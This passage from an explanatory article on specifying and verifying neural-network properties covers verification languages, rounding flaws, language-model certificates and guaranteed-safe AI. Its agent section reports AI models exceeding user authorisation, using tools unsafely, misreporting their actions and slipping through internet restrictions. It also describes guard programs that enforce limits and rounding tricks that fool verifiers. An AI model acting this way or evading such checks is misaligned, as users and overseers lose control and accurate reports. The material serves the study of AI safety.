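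Roy and colleagues published the foundations of version 2.0 in May 2026. A query now starts by declaring each network and the names, sizes and number types of its inputs and outputs.

| What the user wants to do | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a network's outputs on two inputs, as in monotonicity | Merge two copies into one file first | Declare the network twice and state that the two are equal |
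| Compare a network with its compressed version | Merge the two networks first | Declare both |
| Refer to hidden units, as in an activation pattern | Not possible | Declare the hidden layer and give it a name |
| Say whether numbers are 32-bit or 64-bit | Not possible | Give a type for every input and output |
| Find out exactly what a query means | No formal definition | A formal semantics, which defines the mathematical problem for each query |

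Declaring networks separately is also better than merging them, because merging makes the verifier check a file that nobody will deploy and makes it hard to reuse results from one copy of a network for the other.

The semantics of VNN-LIB depends on the semantics of the network format. VNN-LIB files refer to networks in a format called ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues quote its description of convolution, a basic operation in image networks, which is only that the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must define, and build the semantics of VNN-LIB on that list. ONNX still lacks those definitions. A working group has been preparing them for a subset of the format since 2024 but has announced no release date.

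Version 2.0 also can't express some properties directly. It supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines in the power-grid equations still have to go into extra layers of the network.

Even if you can state a property, a tool may not be able to prove it. Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in versions 1.0 and 2.0, and Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on version 1.0 when they didn't recognise something. Only 200 of the 3,618 problems needed version 2.0. The organisers want to use version 2.0 for everything next year.

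### CAISAR and Vehicle

Few people would want to write VNN-LIB by hand, even in the new version. CAISAR and Vehicle let a user write a property once, in something close to ordinary mathematics, and they translate it for a verifier. Both can also load a data set, so one short definition of robustness produces a query for every labelled image.

| | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers it can use | Nine, including competition winners | Far fewer |
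| Several verifiers on one problem | Yes | No |
| Wrong input sizes | The type system can't rule them out | The type checker catches them before verification |
| Use in a proof about a larger system | Not its main purpose | Can pass results to Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs |

Most of this comparison comes from Cordeiro and colleagues, whose team includes developers of both tools. CAISAR is the better choice for an engineer who doesn't know which verifier will succeed. It also handles properties that involve more than one network. Alberti and colleagues give an example in which one network processes an image and a second classifies the result. The property requires the final label to stay correct when the original image changes slightly. CAISAR rewrites the networks so that unmodified verifiers can check such a property.

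Vehicle suits the cruise-control car better, where the proof about the network is only the first of three lemmas. An engineer can import that result into Agda and use it to prove that the car never hits the one in front.

Neither tool makes the verification itself easier. Both send their queries to the same verifiers everyone else uses, so a property that times out when written in VNN-LIB will probably time out with these tools too.

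### Which network the proof is about

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every calculation. The difference is usually tiny, as in the opening example, where using a tolerance of 0.201 instead of 0.2 would remove the problem.

The difference can also be total. Consider the network

g(x) = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

Suppose a network g adds 16,777,216 to its input x and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic, g(x) = x, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so for any x between 0 and 1 the computer rounds x + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216. The network then returns 0, and the property fails on every input it covers.

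Researchers have constructed such failures for real verifiers. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can find misclassified images inside regions that a verifier had declared safe, by searching for places where rounding changes the classification. That year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks that a supposedly complete verifier wrongly reported as robust, because rounding errors in its calculations made it miss part of their behaviour.

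Researchers found both results by deliberately looking for failures. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like g, and most inputs lie far enough from a boundary that rounding doesn't matter. The danger is greater when a company verifies a network from an outside supplier, who could have planted such weights.

The problem has since come up in the competition without anyone planting it. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated a property on one machine might satisfy it on another. They scored the results both exactly and with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers they counted as wrong, or as lacking a valid counterexample, rose from 62 to 495, mostly because of SobolBox.

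A tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds an input that violates only the relaxed version. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input to satisfy the precondition exactly, and ran every counterexample with the same version of the same software. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

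Engineers can protect a proof from rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger property, such as "at least 0.501" instead of "at least 0.5", provided they know that rounding changes the output by less than 0.001. They can also use a verifier that accounts for rounding in its bounds. PyRAT's developers say their verifier does this on ordinary processors, but they don't claim the same for graphics processors. The number types in VNN-LIB 2.0 let a user state which arithmetic the proof should cover, but the verifier still has to account for that arithmetic.

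The network in use can differ from the one on paper in ways other than rounding. Alberti and colleagues mention that software often rescales inputs before the network receives them. This step isn't included in the network file and is part of the embedding gap. Compressing the network for a phone after the proof also creates a different network. A proof should therefore specify the exact file, the number format and the software that will run the network.

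The verifier itself may have bugs. For SoundnessBench, the developers of α,β-CROWN hid a counterexample in each of 50 problems in 2025, so any claimed proof had to be false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall that year, claimed 12 proofs, and another tool, CORA, claimed 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed the test. Kaulen and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer can run two verifiers that use different methods and investigate any disagreement.

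### Do researchers verify only what their tools can express?

Alberti and colleagues partly blame the original VNN-LIB for the focus on local robustness, and several benchmark proposers changed their problems to fit the tools. The Yolo team, for example, replaced most of its object detector with a much smaller network. In the first competition after VNN-LIB 2.0 arrived, proposers submitted four benchmarks that needed it, which suggests that they already had properties they couldn't express in the original format.

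But the focus on robustness is older than the format. Alberti and colleagues say that VNN-LIB's designers built it for a community that already cared about robustness, so the language's limits partly reflect that interest. Determined researchers also got around those limits under version 1.0 to check monotonicity, power balance and the stability of drones, and Khedr and Shoukry verified fairness.

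The available tools are probably why researchers verify some known properties more often than others, but they aren't why so few properties are known. An engineer can't use a better specification language to find out how much imbalance a power grid can tolerate or which features may affect a loan decision. If tools do influence which known properties researchers verify, properties other than robustness should make up a growing share of the competition over the next few years, now that the format allows them.

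A useful property is still worth testing even if no verifier supports it yet. An engineer can state it precisely, then check it on random samples and use attack programs to search for violations. These tests give weaker evidence than a proof, but they test the property the engineer cares about.

### When the network fails the property

A network that fails a good property usually needs more training. Engineers can turn the property into a penalty and add it to the error that training tries to reduce:

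total error = ordinary error + λ · penalty

Here λ sets how much the property matters. Suppose the cruise-control network has to brake at a gap of 16 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, but scores braking at 0.4 and coasting at 0.7. The penalty could be max(0, 0.7 − 0.4) = 0.3, which falls to zero once braking scores at least as high as coasting. Without the ordinary error term, the network might learn to always brake, which also satisfies the property.

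Training can apply the penalty only at sampled points, so the verifier has to check the rest of the region afterwards. If it finds a counterexample, the engineers add that input to the training set and repeat the process. The cersyve benchmark contains safety certificates for controllers in two versions, one from initial training and one from further training. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved the properties for 6 of the 12 networks and refuted them for the other 6. We would expect this split if the further training fixed every network, but Kaulen and colleagues don't say which ones passed.

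The penalty has to match the property the verifier will check. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the two have differed even for robustness. For example, an engineer might train a network to keep its scores nearly constant and then use the verifier to check whether the label stays the same, although neither property implies the other. Generating both the penalty and the verifier's query from one written property would prevent this mismatch, but Cordeiro and colleagues describe that as a goal rather than something engineers can already rely on.

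Training a network to satisfy one property can also make it worse in other ways. Certified training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and Dolcetti and colleagues warn that training for fairness can produce a network that looks fair during training but treats new people unfairly. After retraining, the engineers should repeat the ordinary tests and rerun the proofs of every other property they had verified.

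## Choosing properties for language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of its text triggers actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model would continue with a task without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this a problem of "scope authorization".

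Most people would agree that an agent should do only what its user has authorised, and this requirement is about as clear as "the cars must not collide". But nobody has managed to turn it into a property that a verifier could check.

### What "stay within scope" would have to define

A first attempt might look like this:

for every task g, every environment e and every step t: the action aₜ is in Allowed(g, hₜ)

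Here hₜ is the history of everything the user has said and the agent has done and seen before step t. The formula is short because it does not define the hard parts.

One of these is the action. A single command can start a script that deletes 500 files, and an agent can write a program today that runs next week. A formula that counts only the command as an action omits the deletions.

The environment includes every file, web page and email that the agent might read, including some written by people who want to mislead it. For example, an email might contain the sentence "the owner has approved the transfer". The definition of the history therefore has to distinguish what the user said from what someone else claims the user said.

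Most of the difficulty is in defining Allowed. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. Emptying the recycle bin is probably fine and deleting family photographs is not, but people will disagree about a folder of installers from 2019. The user may not have an opinion until the agent asks. More examples would not settle every case, because the user never decided exactly which files the agent could delete.

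A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software usually picks one at random, which creates a problem that image classifiers don't have. The standard calculation never gives a probability of exactly zero, so unless the software cuts off unlikely text, even the most harmful command has a tiny chance of appearing. The property "the agent never deletes the photographs" is therefore false for almost any agent that can delete them.

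A usable property would limit the probability instead. If the chance of a forbidden action is at most one in a million at every step, it is at most 0.1% over a task of 1,000 steps. (Software can also always pick the most probable text, which removes the chance but none of the other difficulties.)

An agent that does nothing would satisfy every version of the property. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". So the engineers need a second property. For example, they could require the agent to complete at least 90% of a set of tasks for which the user has already given every permission.

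The shelved model had another fault that is easier to state. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it did not always accurately disclose its actions. If the agent has to list its actions in a fixed format, software can compare the list with a log:

- every action in the agent's report is in the log
- every action in the log that changes a file, spends money or contacts someone is in the report

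Neither check depends on what the user wanted. The checks would catch an agent that claims to have run tests it never ran, but not one that truthfully reports running the tests without mentioning that half of them failed.

### Putting the rule on the actions

Nobody can currently prove such properties of a large language model itself, but an engineer can place an ordinary program, called a guard, between the model and its tools. The guard checks each proposed action and blocks any that break a rule. ModelPlex similarly checks each of a controller's actions against a proven envelope.

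Suppose an agent may spend at most 50 euros. The guard keeps a running total S, which starts at 0, and allows a purchase of cost c only if

S + c ≤ 50

It then adds c to S. The total never exceeds 50, whatever the model writes. The proof is one line long, and it still holds after any retraining because it doesn't depend on the network.

The total matters because a limit of 50 euros on each purchase would allow ten purchases and a bill of 500. Rules about order also need memory. "Never email an outsider without approval" becomes

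for every step t: if aₜ sends message m to an outsider, then the user approved m at some earlier step

The approval has to cover the exact text of m. Otherwise the agent could obtain approval for a draft and send something else.

These proofs have their own third lemma, which is that every action passes through the guard and has only the effects the guard's rules account for. If two copies of the agent run at the same time, both may read that 30 euros have been spent and then each spend 20, bringing the total to 70. If a shortcut in the downloads folder points to the photographs, a rule that allows deletions only in that folder may not protect them.

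Mint reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The intended rule was simple, but the restrictions didn't fully enforce it.

A list of forbidden actions doesn't block harmful actions that its writer forgot. A list of permitted actions does block them, but it also blocks harmless steps that nobody thought to include, which brings back the trade-off with laziness. Engineers can reduce both problems by having the guard ask the user about any action on neither list, but if it asks 40 times an hour, the user will soon approve everything without reading.

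Action rules work best where the harm is visible in the action itself, as with money, files and network addresses. They can't express "don't give dangerous medical advice", because a program that checks only an email's recipient can't detect dangerous advice in its text. Enforcing that rule requires a guard that interprets what the text means.

### A proof about reworded questions

A chatbot should disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. Ladner and colleagues mention European legislation that requires this. One way to comply is to use a small classifier to detect such questions and ordinary software to send a fixed, truthful reply whenever one is detected. The property to verify is then that the classifier recognises the question however the user words it.

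The safeNLP benchmark, which supplies the competition's 1,080 problems about sentences, checks a version of this property. It uses two sets of sentences, one with questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other with medical queries. Its proposers built each problem in five steps:

1. Take a sentence of the kind the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate rewordings automatically, by changing letters or words or by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.
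3. Convert every version into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, produces the embeddings and is meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings. For each of the 30 numbers, it runs from the lowest value among the versions to the highest.
5. Ask the verifier to prove that the classifier answers "yes" at every point in the box.

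The classifier is tiny, with one hidden layer of 128 units, and each problem has a time limit of 20 seconds. The verifier never analyses Sentence-BERT or the chatbot.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and three versions of a sentence have embeddings (1, 1), (2, 4) and (5, 3). The smallest box containing them runs from 1 to 5 in the first number and from 1 to 4 in the second, so its area is 12. The triangle between the three points has an area of 5, so more than half the box, including the corner (5, 1), lies outside the triangle. In 30 dimensions a box has over a billion corners, and a handful of rewordings can't be near many of them.

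Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) explain in *NLP Verification* that finding the tightest convex shape around the points would take too much computation in so many dimensions, so they rotate the boxes to fit the points better.

A box contains infinitely many points, and most of them correspond to no sentence. Sentence-BERT turns sentences into numbers but not the reverse, so nobody can recover a sentence from a point's 30 numbers. The usual way to check a suspicious counterexample is to show it to someone who knows the task. But for each of the 647 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, that person would see only 30 numbers and couldn't tell whether anybody could type a question that produces them.

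The opposite error is worse because it makes a successful proof harmful. Casadio and colleagues started from a misspelt message in which a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" A language model rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being a robot. If the rephrased message's embedding lies in the box, a proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

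*ANTONIO* (2023) describes the tool that builds these boxes. The tool can shrink a box to exclude unwanted sentences, or split the sentences into clusters with a smaller box for each. Shrinking excludes only the unwanted sentences that someone has already collected.

### How much a box is worth

For each kind of region, Casadio and colleagues measured how many regions a verifier could prove and how many newly generated rewordings fell inside them. The table gives their results for a classifier with ordinary training and a verifier called ERAN. The first two rows use cubes of a fixed size around each sentence.

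| Region | Robot: proved | Robot: new rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: new rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 each way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, 0.05 each way | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

Someone who reported only the proof rate would choose the smallest cubes. For the medical data, nearly 98% of the properties hold on these cubes, but the cubes contain only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings, so they cover almost nothing a user might write. Casadio and colleagues call this result mathematically sound but useless in practice, and want researchers to report coverage next to every proof rate.

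The boxes are a better choice here than the larger cubes. On the medical data they cover as many rewordings, and ERAN proved ten times as many boxes as cubes. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, and it proved 50% of the medical boxes, while the complete verifier Marabou proved 62%.

Training the classifier on the boxes helped further. Marabou then proved 82% of the medical boxes and α,β-CROWN proved 88%, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell only from 94.5% to 93.5%. This drop is far smaller than the one certified training causes in image classifiers, although the task here has only two labels. For the robot questions, the proved share rose from 12% to 45%.

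The coverage figures overstate how much was verified, because they count every box, whether or not a verifier proved the property for it. One huge box around all the robot questions contains 51% of the new rewordings, but no network in the study passed verification on it. The new rewordings were also generated automatically from the same original sentences, so the figures don't measure how well the boxes cover the ways strangers would phrase the question.

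A classifier that always answers "yes" would pass all 1,080 problems, since every problem requires a "yes". The chatbot would respond to every message by explaining that it is a machine. Measuring ordinary test accuracy would reveal this, and so would verifying a second set of boxes around sentences that require a "no". But those sentences have no common meaning, so it isn't clear what a box around one of them should contain.

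### Certificates from sampled prompts

Verifying a small classifier does not verify the language model that writes the answers. Language models are far too large for the verifiers in the competition, and a 20-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^94 forms. Researchers have therefore turned to statistical certificates, which bound the probability of a bad answer over a stated distribution of prompts.

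Isha Chaudhary and colleagues have worked on such certificates for bias and for knowledge comprehension, and *Lumos* (2025) extends certification to whole systems built around language models. For comprehension, choosing the property becomes a matter of choosing the prompts. For example, a database might record that a drug treats a disease and that the disease affects an organ. A program picks a random chain of linked facts like these, prompts the model with a question that requires the whole chain, and checks the answer against the database.

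If the model answers 200 of 250 such questions correctly, its true success rate on questions from this program is between about 74% and 85%, with 95% confidence. The program is in effect the precondition. Anyone can read it and object that it never generates questions about children's doses, a gap that is harder to spot in a folder of test questions.

The sampling arithmetic and its limits are the same for language models as for other networks, and sampling still doesn't protect against someone who picks the prompts. However, the postcondition can be harder to check for language models. Checking a fact against a database is easy, but deciding whether a paragraph is biased usually takes a person or another language model acting as a judge. Suppose the judge flags none of 3,000 answers, so that the rate of flagged answers is at most 0.1%. If the judge misses half of all biased answers, the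 rate of biased answers may be as high as 0.2%.

So the judge needs a certificate of its own. One approach is to bound its error on new cases using the examples it was trained on. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) belongs to this line of work and constructs certificates from compressed models. A simple bound shows why compression matters. If a description of b bits is enough to specify everything that training changed in the judge, and there are n training examples, then with 95% confidence the error on new cases of the same kind exceeds the training error by at most

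√((b · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples, this margin is 19 percentage points for 1,000 bits and 6 for 100 bits. Testing on 10,000 extra labelled cases would give a margin of about 1 point, so the bound is mainly useful when no labelled cases can be set aside. The error it limits is disagreement with the human labels, which may be wrong or inconsistent.

*NL-PAC* (2026) studies language models that label data according to a written rule, and certifies a minimum error caused by the rule's ambiguity. The certificate covers only a declared set of labels. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 3%, "no" 1%, and all other replies 96%. The certificate applies to the rescaled probabilities, which are 75% for "yes" and 25% for "no". It therefore leaves out the model's most likely reply, perhaps "it depends".

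The wording of the instruction also changed the result. With one of two paraphrases, the certified minimum was zero because the model concentrated its probability on a single label. A reader who saw only the zero might wrongly conclude that the instruction was clear, so it is worth asking for the underlying probabilities along with any such certificate.

### Proofs that follow the model's own method

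A verifier normally treats a network as a long series of arithmetic operations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by first working out what method the network had learned. Their networks were similar to language models but very small, and were trained to read a list of numbers and return the largest. The property to be proved was a lower bound on accuracy over all lists.

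Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 64⁴ lists, nearly 17 million, would be a proof. But the network might work by attention, which gives each number a weight, with the largest number getting most of the weight. If someone discovers this, checking the 2,016 pairs of a larger and a smaller number may be enough.

Say these checks show that the largest number always has at least 90% of the weight. With all the weight, it would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any other. Any other number with all the weight would put the right answer at most 20 points behind. The right answer therefore leads by at least

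0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

and the network is correct on every list. If the checks guarantee only 60% of the weight, the same sum gives −2 and the proof fails. The network may still be correct, because the proof assumes that the worst attention and the worst rival occur together.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. They also propose using the bound to test the understanding, since a mistaken account of the mechanism will give a weak one. The main obstacle was the sum of many small deviations with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and the losses accumulate from step to step. They had little success shortening the part of the proof that deals with how attended numbers influence the answer.

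The networks have one layer and lack standard components of real language models, and in deeper networks those deviations would have more steps in which to accumulate. The property to prove can also be harder to define for an agent than "return the largest number," which has a full definition. If researchers found the mechanism an agent uses to decide whether to ask for permission, they could perhaps prove that the agent asks whenever the mechanism is active, but someone would still have to specify when it should be active.

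In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes going a step further and replacing the network with a program. In what he calls a toy example, an automated method extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof is about the program, so the owner should run the program instead of the network. Discarding the network is no loss for addition, but it would be a loss for translation, because nobody has a definition of a correct translation to check the extracted program against.

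### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan applies the reasoning of the cruise-control example to AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
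- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the car, the world model would be the equations for the gap and the closing speed, the specification would be that the gap stays above zero, and the verifier would check the braking rule. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

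The world model may also be a set of models, which is how the plan handles ignorance. Suppose a car's chance of a crash on a trip is one in 1,000 on wet roads and zero on dry ones. If one trip in ten is wet, the overall chance is one in 10,000. If nobody knows how often the roads are wet, the verifier has to assume that they always are, so it can guarantee only that the chance is at most one in 1,000.

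Dalrymple also led the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The programme's central idea is a "gatekeeper", which lets another AI system act only once there is evidence that the action meets a specification. The gatekeeper is the guard from the spending example with a world model added, so that it can judge an action by its consequences.

### Can anyone specify harm?

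Critics have concentrated on the first two components, and their objection is strongest for the highest-stakes applications. For example, supporters have proposed a machine that makes DNA only if the risk of a harmful use stays below a set limit. Calculating that risk directly would require a world model that predicts what an unfamiliar virus does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple bacterium, while a human body has trillions of cells, most of them far more complicated.

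Misinformation raises a different problem. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone gives it a false caption, so the harm depends on how someone later uses the picture. Even a perfect simulation of the world wouldn't settle whether a given use counts as deception.

Supporters can reasonably answer part of this. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model need not be complete, and that it should overestimate risks where it can't be exact. For example, the DNA machine could reject every sequence that isn't on an approved list. This would exclude unfamiliar viruses without requiring a simulation of the human body. But it would also exclude new sequences that researchers need for good reasons, and someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

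Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the system. A hospital's infusion pump can work well within narrow limits. A general assistant is useful because people bring it tasks that nobody listed in advance, so the exaggeration that makes a proof possible would make it much less useful.

Supporters also reply that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are feasible to verify. They expect AI to do much of the proving. Both replies are plausible answers to doubts about the verifier, but they help less with the specification, because someone must still choose which statement to prove, even with a system that can prove any true statement.

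Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical, partly because even simplified forms of checking a system's own meaning are NP-complete. That result shouldn't be too discouraging, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and the best tools still solve most of the competition's problems. The difficulty of stating what people mean is a better argument, because faster computers don't reduce it.

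In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim. Tegmark, by contrast, would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling drugs. The analogy supports bounds better than proofs, because drug companies establish safety by testing on samples of patients, without a complete model of the human body.

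Even if the proof is perfect, a person who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot directly check that the network at the other end is the one the proof covers. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have suggested hardware that will not run any program without a valid proof. Users would then need to trust the hardware, so somebody would have to inspect the chips and the data centre, and inspect them again after every repair.

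## Testing a property before relying on a proof of it

In formal verification, people often spend more time preparing a check than the computer spends running it. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying aircraft and other autonomous systems. For one design of an automated air traffic control system, people spent more than 100 hours writing the system model and its properties, and the computer checked them in less than 10. In a follow-up study, people spent over 1,000 hours preparing 1,620 checks, which each took the computer about five minutes, or 135 hours in total.

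Even a property that took a long time to write can be wrong or useless, so it needs its own tests. The set of eight tests below combines published work with new material, and the last column of the table shows which is which.

| Test | Question | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Which harm becomes impossible or rarer if the property holds? | Published concern, new procedure |
| Validity | Would a correct network ever violate it? | Published measures; having people label samples from the region is new |
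| Non-triviality | Does a constant network pass? | Adapted from checks on computer chips |
| Discrimination | Does it separate good networks from deliberately damaged ones? | Adapted from software testing |
| Coverage | What share of held-out operational inputs meets the precondition? | Published measures |
| Compatibility | Can it hold together with the other properties and with adequate accuracy? | Published for logical conflicts; the accuracy part is new |
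| Provability | Can a verifier settle it for the network people will use? | Competition practice, applied to the deployed network |
| Survival of retraining | Does it still make sense, and still hold, after retraining? | New |

### A perfect score for a useless network

Suppose a data set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and a classifier answers "dog" to everything. It gives "dog" a score of 1 and every other label a score of 0, whatever the input. For any two images x and x₀,

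‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ = 0

Standard robustness therefore holds for every radius ε and every tolerance δ, and Lipschitz robustness holds with L = 0. A verifier would prove the property around all 10,000 photographs, even though the classifier mislabels 9,000 of them.

A lender can get the same result by rejecting everyone, even if 700 of 1,000 applicants would have repaid a loan. Every applicant receives the same decision, so the rule is individually fair regardless of which features are allowed to differ. Approval rates are equal because they are zero in every group. Error rates are also equal, because in every group the lender rejects everyone who would have repaid and lends to no one who would have defaulted.

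To run the non-triviality test, an engineer replaces the network with each possible constant answer, or with a low, a middle and a high value if the output is a number. The property fails the test if any constant satisfies it. The engineer doesn't need a verifier to check this, because the output is already known. The robustness property passes the test if it also requires the correct label, since the classifier that always answers "dog" then satisfies it for only the 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs labelled "dog".

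Many sensible properties fail this test. For example, a car that always brakes satisfies the braking rule. That rule should therefore be paired with a second rule, such as "at closing speeds up to 10 m/s, coast whenever the gap is above 60 metres". Always braking violates the second rule and always coasting violates the first, so no constant output satisfies both.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies a related filter to properties generated from data. It discards any property whose permitted output range is more than 20% of the full range, because any network would satisfy a wide enough range. This filter would remove "between 0 and 10,000 hours" from the bearing rules.

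A property can score well on other measures and still be trivial. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives properties from older algorithms that engineers already trust. One of these properties is for Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer should send data over a busy connection. The property covers 74% to 79% of the situations that the two older algorithms met in the test data. But it only forbids leaving the sending rate unchanged, so a network that always increased the rate would satisfy it and make the congestion worse.

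### Conditions that never apply

"Every request is eventually granted" is true of a system that never receives a request. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* uses this example to explain vacuity, where a property holds for an uninteresting reason. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a report that when engineers first verify a new chip, typically 20% of properties pass vacuously, and that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the property or the assumed environment.

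A typing mistake can make a property hold for every neural network. ACAS Xu Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. If an engineer swaps the two numbers, the precondition requires a distance of at least 1,800 feet and at most 1,500 feet. No input meets it, so every network passes. To detect the mistake, the engineer can keep the precondition and use the verifier to try to prove something impossible, such as "the first score is both above 1 and below 0". If the proof succeeds, no input meets the precondition.

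A property can also contain an unnecessary condition. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check that replaces one part of a formula with "false" and tests whether the system still satisfies the changed formula. For an if-then property, this amounts to dropping one of the conditions after "if". One example is the rule "if vibration is above 8 mm/s and temperature is above 90 °C, then the remaining life is at most 100 hours". If the network still satisfies the rule without the temperature condition, the engineers can ask an expert whether the shorter, stronger rule is also correct.

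*LASA* (2025) uses a language model both to write properties for chips and to check each one against nine vacuity rules. Dropping conditions from a property and rerunning the verifier is slower, but the result doesn't depend on a model assessing its own output.

### Name the harm

Seshia and colleagues point out that some misclassifications matter more than others, and that an attack on a network means little if nobody knows its effect on the whole system. To test whether a property is relevant, the person who wants the proof should complete this sentence: "If the property holds, then this harm cannot happen, or will happen less often, because..." Someone who operates the system then looks for ways the harm could still happen even if the property holds.

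The calculation with v²/10 shows what follows if a network satisfies the braking rule. Satisfying Property 3 does not ensure that the aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision, because at equal altitude the near collision happens whichever advisory the network gives.

When there is no such calculation, a record of past failures can help. Suppose a camera network has missed 40 pedestrians: 25 in the dark, 12 behind parked cars and 3 because of sensor noise. Robustness to small pixel changes could have prevented at most the 3 caused by sensor noise. The record doesn't include harms that haven't happened yet, such as the first deliberate attack, so the case for preventing an attack has to be based on who might attack and how.

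A property can be relevant even when the stakes are low. Chaudhary and colleagues also studied Pensieve, a network that picks the quality of streaming video. They found an input where the player had only four seconds of video in reserve and the last download had been slow. Pensieve chose the highest quality, so the picture might freeze. One of the older algorithms, a simple rule based on the reserve, chose the lowest. A property that forbids choosing the highest quality in this situation prevents a harm that any viewer would recognise.

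### Ask people for the right answer

A property is invalid if a correct network would violate it. To check for this, engineers can draw 300 inputs at random from the region the property covers and have three people label each one without seeing the property or the network's answer. If the correct answer violates the postcondition for even one input, the property is invalid. If no violations are found, engineers can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of inputs in the region would produce one.

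Random sampling is a poor way to check a pixel neighbourhood, because nearly every sample looks like the original photograph with light static. An image with a faint pedestrian in it would almost never come up. So engineers should also measure the distance between every pair of images with different labels. If any such pair lies within ε of each other, the robustness property is invalid around both images.

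Casadio and colleagues have people judge automatically generated rewordings of sentences. They also propose embedding error, a measure of the extent to which a verified region contains sentences with the wrong meaning. For example, a region meant for "Are you a robot?" might contain a question about enjoying conversation.

Sometimes people don't need to label the data, because the right answer arrives later. One network that Jin and colleagues consider predicts the speed of a mobile connection from its last four speeds. Experts wrote rules for its predictions, for instance that a steady rise should continue. These rules covered 328,626 cases in the data, and in 34,121 of them the actual next speed broke the rule. A network that predicted every speed correctly would therefore violate the experts' rules in about 10% of covered cases.

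(Jin and colleagues also certify a minimum accuracy for each property, but their formula counts every input outside the precondition as a success. A property that covers 1% of inputs and is wrong about all of them would score 99%. In their largest experiment, with 4,096 inputs per network, every generated property met its certified accuracy although 57% of the covered cases broke the rules.)

An older, trusted algorithm can also be used in place of a correct network. Chaudhary and colleagues measure how often such algorithms satisfy each property, and call this rate the property's confidence. The two older algorithms violated their Aurora property in 19% and 21% of the covered test cases, so it does badly on this measure as well. Someone should look at those cases before counting the same behaviour as a fault in a network, though the violations don't prove that the property is wrong, because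 people want the new network to do better than the old algorithms.

### Damage the network on purpose

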